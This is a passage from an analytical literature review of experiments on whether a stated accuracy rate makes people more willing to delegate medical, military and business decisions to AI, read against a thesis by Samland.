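Samland's data cannot separate ethics from loss as explanations for reluctance to delegate, because every closure in the experiment put local people out of work and no market entry did. A clearer test would also include a harmless closure, such as shutting an automated warehouse with no staff, and a harmful market entry, such as one that requires moving jobs abroad. Ethics would be the better explanation if people were reluctant to delegate both of the decisions that put people out of work, and loss would be the better explanation if they were reluctant to delegate both closures.

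## Stated accuracy in healthcare decisions

Medical experiments have tested more directly than Samland's whether greater accuracy leads people to choose an AI system. Most concern patients choosing who should diagnose or treat them. Clinicians instead decide whether to follow an AI's result, and an executive's position differs from that of both groups.

A patient risks her own health and answers to nobody else. She may make the choice only once and may never learn whether another provider would have diagnosed her better. Clinicians make similar decisions many times a week, and later tests often reveal which results were wrong. They also answer to patients, employers and sometimes a court. An executive considering a market entry gets as little feedback as the patient but, like the clinician, acts for other people and has to justify the decision. In Freisinger and Schneider's layoff study,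 people deciding for others were less willing to delegate to AI than people deciding for themselves, so patients may be more open to an accurate system than executives are.

### When the doctor and the AI are equally accurate

Patients tend to prefer a human to an AI that is no more accurate. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than the same care from a human. They would also pay more to switch from an AI to a human than from a human to an AI. In several of these experiments, participants read that the two had the same accuracy rate, so they probably did not prefer the human because they believed AI makes more mistakes on average.

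Longoni and colleagues attribute resistance to medical AI to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is unusual about a particular patient. An accuracy rate is an average over many patients, and someone who thinks she is unlike them may doubt that it applies to her. The doctor's rate is an average too, but she may expect the doctor to notice what makes her different. The researchers found more resistance among people who considered themselves more unusual. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when participants were choosing for someone else, and when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis is consistent with this explanation, since it found that AI's capability mattered little where people wanted personal treatment.

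A patient's friend has less reason than the patient to think the case is unique and, unlike a manager, doesn't have to answer to a board. This may explain why the result for choices made on someone else's behalf seems to conflict with the layoff study.

The finding about support matches patient surveys. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62% of 12,652 patients had a positive attitude toward facilities that use AI software to help with diagnosis. Patients seem to object mainly to delegating decisions to AI, and much less to a doctor who relies on its advice.

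### What a more accurate AI is worth to patients

Three of the experiments by Longoni and colleagues varied accuracy. Participants compared two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. The first provider was always human. The second was either another human or an AI, and performed as well as the first, slightly better or much better.

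Longoni and colleagues emphasised that people preferred a superior AI less strongly than they preferred an equally superior human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) pointed out in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* that people still preferred the superior AI to the inferior human. The table shows the average ratings when the second provider was an AI.

| Type of care | AI slightly better | AI much better |
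|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are significantly above 4. Pezzo and Beckstead also note that the original analysis found no interaction between accuracy and type of provider. If people were less sensitive to performance when the provider was an AI, as Longoni and colleagues had described, better performance should have raised ratings less for an AI than for a human. The data fit a simpler account, in which people rate an AI lower by a fixed amount but respond to its accuracy much as they would to a doctor's.

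In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni and colleagues agree that better performance can outweigh the dislike of AI, and say they never claimed otherwise. As evidence, they cite another of their experiments, in which people chose among three providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). The effects on a provider's appeal, estimated from these choices, were −29.78 for being an AI, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for cost. Longoni and colleagues conclude that the type of provider mattered most, followed closely by accuracy.

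This ranking assumes that the three numbers are in comparable units, and they probably aren't. Researchers commonly scale such results so that the differences between the best and worst version of each feature add up to 100 times the number of features, which would be 300 here. The published numbers come close to 300 if 26.54 is the value of one percentage point of accuracy and 2.24 is the cost of one dollar. If so, the average dislike of AI is worth:

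29.78 / 26.54 ≈ 1.1 percentage points of accuracy

29.78 / 2.24 ≈ $13

The average participant would then have chosen an AI that was 84% accurate over a doctor who was 81% accurate at the same price. Participants also disagreed widely about AI. The standard deviation of its estimated value was 52.23, so if opinions followed a bell curve, almost three in ten preferred the AI even at equal accuracy and price.

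The 19-point gap between Samland's two accuracy rates had a much smaller effect than the value these patients put on a single percentage point would suggest. This may be because the patients saw the rates side by side and only had to notice which was higher, while Samland's participants saw one rate and had nothing to compare it with.

### Seeing one success rate or two

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray tested both situations with the same medical case. A car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed. Surgery could prevent the paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or an autonomous computer system called HealthComp must decide whether to operate.

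In one experiment, 201 people chose whether a doctor or HealthComp should decide. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose HealthComp, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. This is one of the largest effects of a stated success rate among the experiments described so far.

In a second experiment, each person read about only one decision-maker, either HealthComp or the doctor, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. After exclusions, 409 people rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make the choice. The success rate had no significant effect on the ratings. HealthComp with a 95% success rate averaged 2.63, while the doctor with a 75% rate averaged 2.94, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067).

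This second experiment closely resembles Samland's. Participants saw one of two fairly high success rates, 20 percentage points apart, and answered on a five-point scale. It also found no statistically significant effect, though the effect may have been similar in size. HealthComp's average rating across both success rates was 2.49. If about equal numbers of people saw each rate, its rating was roughly a quarter of a point higher at 95% than at 75%, close to Samland's gap of 0.29 points. With about 100 people in each group, the minimum detectable effect for HealthComp was about 0.44 points, so this experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

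Bigman and Gray's explanation is that the machine's advantage is much more obvious in a direct comparison. This is plausible, but everyone in the second experiment had also read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and they apparently made little use of that benchmark.

Participants in the two experiments also answered different questions. Someone can think it wrong for any machine to decide whether a child has surgery and still choose the machine if the alternative is a doctor who fails five times as often. Samland's question falls between the two, because participants said how likely they were to leave the decision to the AI but weren't told how good the alternative was.

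Other experiments in the paper suggest that people object to more than the risk of error. Even when the surgery succeeded and the child recovered, people rated it less acceptable for HealthComp to make the decision (2.71) than for the doctor (3.43). Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. When 100 people were offered a choice of who should decide, 64 chose the doctor with HealthComp's advice, 32 chose the doctor alone, and only four chose HealthComp alone. These participants read no success rates, so most chose to include HealthComp's advice without being told how accurate it was.

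### A doctor who says the AI is more accurate

Patients rarely see two success rates side by side. More often, a doctor they know recommends a test or a clinic. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, tested the effect of such a recommendation in a survey of 2,675 American adults. Participants imagined that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. They chose between a specialist doctor and a clinic where an AI would do all the analysis.

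The researchers randomly varied eight details of the case. In half the versions, the participant's own doctor said that scientific studies had proved the AI more accurate than even specialist physicians. This statement raised the odds of choosing the AI by 48%. Overall, 47.1% of participants chose the AI, after weighting to represent the US population. These figures imply that roughly 42% chose the AI without the statement and 52% with it.

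Accuracy had the largest effect of the eight details, but about half of the participants still chose the specialist when their own doctor said the specialist was less accurate than the AI. A promise that a trained counsellor would listen to the patient raised the odds of choosing the AI by 27%, and a doctor presenting the AI clinic as the usual choice raised them by 25%. Participants who trusted AI companies more were also more likely to choose the AI. An extra 1.5 points of trust, on a scale from −5 to 5, was associated with about as large an increase as the accuracy statement produced, but the researchers did not vary trust, so this association may have other causes.

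The statement may have had a modest effect because it contained no number. Participants could not tell whether the AI was 1 point or 20 points more accurate than a specialist. Every version also said the AI became more accurate with each case, so participants who did not read the statement may still have thought the AI was very good.

Human oversight made no significant difference. In half the versions, the doctor promised to explain the results and use them in a final opinion, which the researchers had expected to make the AI more attractive. But the promise covered results from either clinic, so it gave participants little reason to switch from the specialist to the AI. The finding therefore may not contradict Longoni and colleagues, whose participants stopped resisting AI when it only supported a doctor's decision.

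This survey is much better evidence than Samland's study about whether information on accuracy affects choices. Its main analysis included about 1,100 people in each accuracy condition, enough to reliably detect an effect about a quarter the size of the smallest that Samland's study could. The attention check asked which disease the participant had read about, not what the doctor had said about accuracy, so it was less likely to distort the accuracy result. But the survey took place in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, and patients who now use AI every day may respond differently.

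### Serious consequences with fixed success rates

The healthcare experiment closest to a business decision kept accuracy fixed. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that provides a service to customers and to choose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry it out. The algorithm had a 70% chance of success and the humans 60%. Participants earned €4 if the service succeeded, which depended on drawing a winning card from a pack of ten. The pack had seven winning cards for the algorithm and six for the humans.

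Each student read about one of six services, and only the service differed between versions. The researchers classed three of the services as having serious consequences and three as having trivial ones.

| Service | Average perceived gravity (0–10) | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45% |
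| Choosing recipes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 76% |

Overall, 51% of participants chose the algorithm for a serious service and 71% for a trivial one (p = 0.014). Filiz and colleagues call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people avoid the better option most often where mistakes do the most harm.

The experiment shows that many people will reject a more accurate system even when they are shown both success rates. But choosing the humans cost participants only 40 cents on average, so they had little reason to override a general feeling that a doctor should read a scan. A company that could lose millions through a bad decision has more reason to base its choice on the success rates.

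Perceived gravity may not fully explain the difference between the services. Across all participants, each extra point of perceived gravity lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by about 3.9 percentage points. Participants rated the serious services about 2.5 points higher in gravity than the trivial ones, which accounts for only about half of the 20-percentage-point gap in choosing the algorithm. People may also have known that computers already forecast the weather well, or thought that a criminal case needs human judgement whatever the consequences.

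Within healthcare, Robertson and colleagues found no significant difference between leukaemia, which can be fatal, and sleep apnoea, which they described as a matter of comfort and lifestyle. Their result makes a difference of more than about five percentage points unlikely. Seriousness may therefore matter less when the tasks are more alike.

### What clinicians need to know

None of these experiments tested clinicians, who would need more information than a single accuracy rate. A doctor needs to know how much to trust the particular result she receives, and a system's positive results can be much more or less reliable than its negative ones.

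Medical researchers therefore usually give two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Sensitivity is the same as recall in the earlier market-entry example.

Suppose two AI systems each examine 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a disease. Both systems make 50 mistakes, so both are 95% accurate.

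| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients it identifies (sensitivity) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Healthy patients it clears (specificity) | 905 of 950 (95%) | 940 of 950 (99%) |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Positive results that are right | 45 of 90 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Negative results that are wrong | 5 of 910 (0.5%) | 40 of 980 (4%) |

With either system, a positive result means an even chance that the patient is sick. But a negative result from system A reduces the chance of disease from 5% to about 0.5%, which may be low enough to send the patient home. A negative result from system B reduces it only to about 4%, so the doctor learns almost nothing. If she knew only that both systems were 95% accurate, she couldn't tell which one to rely on.

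Accuracy also depends on what share of the patients have the disease. In a specialist clinic where half of them do, system A would be about 93% accurate and system B only about 59%, even if their sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A hospital can use sensitivity and specificity to estimate how a system will perform on its own patients, but not an accuracy rate alone.

Clinicians can also often examine the scan themselves, so they depend less on any stated rate. Filiz and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gaube and others that compared experienced radiologists with emergency physicians who had less experience reading chest X-rays. Its results suggest that algorithm aversion may increase with experience. A radiologist who has read thousands of X-rays has good reason to trust her own reading and can recognise obvious mistakes by the AI.

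An experiment could give some clinicians the accuracy rate and others the sensitivity and specificity, then measure how often they follow positive and negative results. With system B, well-informed clinicians should order more tests after a negative result, even though the system is 95% accurate. If they did so only when they knew the sensitivity, a finding that the accuracy rate had no effect might mean that clinicians lacked useful information, not that they ignored performance.

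### Whether healthcare contradicts Samland's result

The effect of stated accuracy varies greatly between these experiments, and it is largest where people can compare the AI directly with a human.

| Experiment | Change in what people read about the AI | Information about the human alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, choice | 75% to 95% success | This doctor succeeds 75% of the time | Share choosing the AI rises from 7% to 72% |
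| Robertson and colleagues | No statement to "more accurate" | Specialists are less accurate, with no figure | Share choosing the AI rises by about 10 points |
| Bigman and Gray, rating | 75% to 95% success | Doctors succeed 75% of the time on average | Not significant, roughly 0.25 points out of 5 |
| Samland | 80% to 99% accuracy | None | Not significant, about 0.29 points out of 5 |

Samland's null result doesn't conflict with the significant effect in the survey by Robertson and colleagues. The survey's 48% increase in odds corresponds to about 0.22 standard deviations, and the difference in Samland's data is about 0.25. A study of Samland's size would detect an effect as large as the survey's only about a quarter of the time.

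Bigman and Gray's first experiment found a much larger effect, but its participants faced a different choice, between two decision-makers with known success rates. Samland's participants knew the AI's rate but had to guess their own, and those who guessed well below 80% may have preferred either system to their own judgement.

Executives are usually in the same position as Samland's participants, because few companies know how often their own strategic decisions turn out to be right. If a company estimated this rate and compared it with the vendor's figure for the AI, the healthcare results suggest that the AI's accuracy could have a much larger effect. The effect might still be smaller than in Bigman and Gray's experiment, where participants compared a machine with a stranger, because an executive would have to accept an unflattering number about herself.

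Much of the healthcare research that Samland cites has little bearing on this question. The thesis draws on Benzinger and colleagues and on Demaree-Cotton and colleagues for arguments about whether AI should help with ethical decisions in medicine. It cites Lone and colleagues for the point that AI that is not 100% accurate is a risk when the stakes are high. These are reasons to expect accuracy to matter, but they do not test whether a stated rate changes what people delegate. Bigman and Gray's second experiment does test this, and its null result is the closest precedent for Samland's. The thesis's literature review cites their paper for the general aversion to machines that make moral decisions, but does not mention the experiments on success rates.

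## Stated reliability in military decisions

Soldiers often have to decide whether to trust a machine's output, and they may have only seconds to do it. Wrongly accepting or rejecting that output can kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile systems killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to errors in automated identification and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

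Military researchers usually call the share of a system's outputs that are correct its "reliability", so stated reliability means much the same as stated accuracy. They studied reliability long before current AI. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) examined how reliability affects an infantry soldier's decision to shoot under time pressure. *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008) studied sixty command-and-control teams, each with one person and two software agents.

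Samland's thesis makes little use of this research. The military sources it cites for context are largely ethical arguments about whether machines should make such decisions, and these arguments provide no evidence of how a stated accuracy rate affects what people delegate.

### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

In an early experiment, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) directly tested the effect of disclosing the reliability of an aid that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A device on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose transponder has failed. The soldier therefore needs to know how often "no reply" means an enemy.

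Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such choices, gives the best threshold for shooting. If we leave civilians aside and count only the costs of mistakes, it is:

*β* = [P(friend) / P(enemy)] × [cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy]

The soldier should shoot if what she sees is more than *β* times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. Suppose shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy. If 80% of targets that don't reply are enemies, *β* is 0.25 × 4, or 1. If only 60% are, *β* is about 2.7, and she should wait for much clearer evidence. Shooting more readily than the threshold allows after "no reply" means relying on the aid too much, and holding back too often means relying on it too little.

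Bryant (2009) summarises the results in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report for Canada's defence research agency. Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability from experience, but those who learned the true figure trusted the aid and relied on it more appropriately. More appropriate reliance is a better outcome than more reliance, because a low figure should make people more cautious. Bryant does not report how large the improvement was.

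People who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and people who trusted it more relied on it more. Yet beliefs about reliability did not correlate strongly with reliance. Bryant suggests that these beliefs influence reliance through trust. This is plausible, but indirect relationships are also harder to detect. If belief had a correlation of 0.5 with trust, and trust had one of 0.5 with reliance, the correlation between belief and reliance would be only 0.25 if trust were the sole link, which a small experiment could easily miss.

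The way a display shows reliability also matters. In a follow-up, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that people relied on the aid more appropriately when one graphic combined its answer and its reliability than when the display kept them apart. People were also better at telling friends from enemies when the graphic faded and broke up as reliability fell. The analogies that He, Buijsman and Gadiraju tested in their loan experiment, such as comparisons with weather forecasts and French trains, did not help people in this way. Perhaps a fading symbol works better because users can take it in at a glance, without having to think through an analogy.

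These experiments predate current AI and simulated an aid that answered one narrow question. Later military studies have used AI advice and much larger samples, but most describe the aid's reliability in words instead of giving a number. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) examines the related question of how the accuracy of recommendations affects trust when pilots control uncrewed aircraft.

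### Describing an AI as well tested

In the largest of these studies, Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants made ten identifications, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received an answer from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their own.

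Participants read that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was "still undergoing testing". They switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The more favourable description raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and 1.6 points when it was a human. Both effects were statistically significant.

An effect of 1.7 points is tiny, about 0.04 standard deviations. If each person made only one decision, researchers would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. But the measure understates the effect. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right, so it contradicted the participant's answer only about half the time. If no participants switched when the advice agreed with them, they followed a little under half of the advice that contradicted them, and the description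 changed this by about 3.4 points.

The wording may also have been too vague to have much effect. It describes how much testing a system has had but not how accurate it was. An AI that has finished its tests might be right 95% of the time or 65%, and participants had to guess which. The description also did not predict how accurate the advice would be, since both versions were right in about half of the rounds. Participants could not have learned this because the feedback stopped after the practice rounds.

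The description of the AI made more difference to people who did well in practice. Those who did badly switched at about the same rate whichever description they read. Those who got all five practice rounds right switched about 20% of the time for the well-tested AI and 16% for the other. This fits the earlier rule for delegating, because more capable people need a better adviser. But the average participant got only 2.65 of the five rounds right, so perfect scores were probably rare.

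The description also made less difference to people with below-average trust in AI, while those with more trust were substantially more likely to switch when the AI was well tested. A vendor's accuracy rate may likewise have little effect on executives who distrust AI. However, Horowitz and Kahn did not assign trust at random, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways.

How often people switched to the AI's answer varied more with their knowledge of AI than with how the AI was described. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's familiarity with AI, experience of it and factual knowledge into one index. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% near the middle and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. On this account,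 beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge expect too much of it, and experts know when to question it.

The evidence for the last step is limited. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the top of the curve depends on very few people. Switching less also doesn't necessarily mean judging better, because someone who ignores good advice switches less too. However, Horowitz and Kahn report that, among people who did badly in practice, those with more AI background used the AI's advice more accurately.

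### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched when the adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 11.4% | 4.6% |
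| Switched when it had "extensive testing" | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, after adjustment for other differences | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The description nearly doubled the cadets' rate of switching but had no detectable effect on the public's. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent suggests this difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). The public's result is also compatible with the small effect in the full survey, which a sample of 702 would probably be too small to detect. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice those in its text, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

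Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets respond to signs of "justified confidence", such as error rates and the extent of testing. But the experiment varied only the sentence about testing, so it doesn't show how cadets would respond to an error rate. The well-tested adviser was also no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to what they read and had no way to respond to how good the advice was.

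Military training may explain the cadets' behaviour, but so may other differences between them and the public. The cadets were much better at the task, and on average they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the public agreed. They also took part three years later, by which time ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and attitudes when they compared how often each group followed wrong advice, but they could not adjust for the gap in time. They say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

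They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of decisions, which would mean cadets are as prone to algorithm aversion as anyone else. This figure is probably much too high. The analysis covers 516 decisions by cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice (236 × 5 × 44%, or about 519), so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

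### Senior officers and stated precision

Senior officers, unlike cadets identifying aircraft in an exercise, help decide which systems an army uses and how. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine versions of a scenario in which the US Army uses a new AI technology in a large war. Nine details varied at random, including the AI's precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died and who regulated the technology. Officers rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

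Average trust was 0.59 when precision was "moderate", 0.62 when it was "substantial" and 0.70 when it was "maximum". The 0.11 difference between moderate and maximum was statistically significant. It equals about 0.44 points on the original scale, which is larger than the 0.29-point gap in Samland's data. Most of the increase came between substantial and maximum, which fits Dietvorst and Bharti's idea that people see little difference between mediocre systems but notice a nearly perfect one.

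Officers responded to precision even though each scenario also described the results, such as the number of deaths and the contribution to the mission. But they read nine scenarios in a row, so they could see that precision varied, whereas each of Samland's participants saw only one accuracy rate. Lushenko also defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. By that definition, greater precision should increase trust almost automatically.

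The survey also varied human control, which is closer to the question of delegation. Trust was 0.09 lower for a fully autonomous system than for one that shared control with a person. If the effects add up, raising precision from moderate to maximum would slightly more than offset the trust lost by removing the person. That may not hold for the use of force, because Lushenko found that autonomy reduced trust more when the AI carried out strikes. Civilian deaths affected trust far more than precision or autonomy did, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest.

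The officers' comments suggest that their accuracy thresholds differed. One wrote about strike systems with no human to hold accountable: "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy". That officer would presumably reject an 80% accurate system and might accept a 99% accurate one. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

The scenario describes a technology that an army uses in combat, on the ground, in the air or in space. Officers were not asked whether they would let an AI decide to start or end a war. Lushenko still presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, arguing that officers probably use similar criteria at every level, and suggests that researchers who disagree should test strategic decisions explicitly.

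### Trust, approval and public support

Officers can approve a system without trusting it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls this a serious problem. An officer might approve a targeting system because policymakers want it, or because an enemy has one, and then check every output or ignore the system. Lushenko notes that officers may have no choice about adopting AI, although senior officers have some say in how to develop it and train people to use it.

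Brookings' *Trust but verify*, which appears to describe the same experiment, refers to service members' "willingness to partner" with AI, although the survey question was about trust. Neither is the same as willingness to delegate, since an officer can be happy to work with a targeting system and still insist on approving each strike.

Public support is a separate question, because citizens are judging what others should be allowed to do and won't have to decide whether to rely on the system themselves. Lushenko cites work by Kreps and colleagues (2023) in which greater accuracy and less machine control increased public support for military AI. He also cites an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) on fully autonomous weapons, in which proneness to error affected Americans' support more than any other factor, and misidentifying targets reduced it most. Bigman and Gray found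 that people's aversion to machines making moral decisions also extended to a military scenario.

In business, the equivalent of public support is what shareholders, employees and customers think of a company that lets AI make its decisions. They might care a great deal about a system's error rate even if the executive who uses it does not. A board that expects criticism after a failure could then insist on a high stated accuracy for reasons largely unrelated to the executive's own judgement.

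### Aircraft identification and market entry

An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so engineers can test an identification system on thousands of known aircraft. A stated reliability of 90% then has a clear meaning, provided the battlefield resembles the test. That resemblance may not last. Bryant points out that irregular opponents change tactics quickly and may dress like civilians. A decision to enter a market has no known correct answer to test against, so a vendor must first choose what counts as a right decision.

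Repetition also makes reliability easier to judge. Over 100 identifications, soldiers and their commanders would notice the difference between an 80% accurate system and a 99% accurate one. An executive who delegates a single market entry will probably get a good decision from either system, so a success would give her almost no evidence of which one she had bought.

Horowitz and Kahn measured a very small effect in their military task, but they gave participants only a sentence about testing, not an accuracy rate. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a rate would have had as little effect. A stated rate should matter more in this task than in an executive's decision, because a person with seven seconds to identify an aircraft has little to go on except what she sees and what she knows about the adviser, while an executive can spend months on research.

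People who make fast, repeated decisions with an automated system can become complacent about its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice more often when a system had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Organisations can add to the problem by telling staff, in standing procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. An executive considering a single market entry has no time to become complacent, though she might if the same system had already written a hundred good reports for her.

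The military findings therefore apply most readily to routine business decisions, such as whether to block a suspicious payment. A bank can test a fraud detection system on past payments, tell its staff how often an alert is correct and measure whether they respond appropriately, much as Wang and colleagues did. Entering a market is more like deciding to go to war, and none of these experiments asked officers to delegate that decision to an AI at any stated accuracy.
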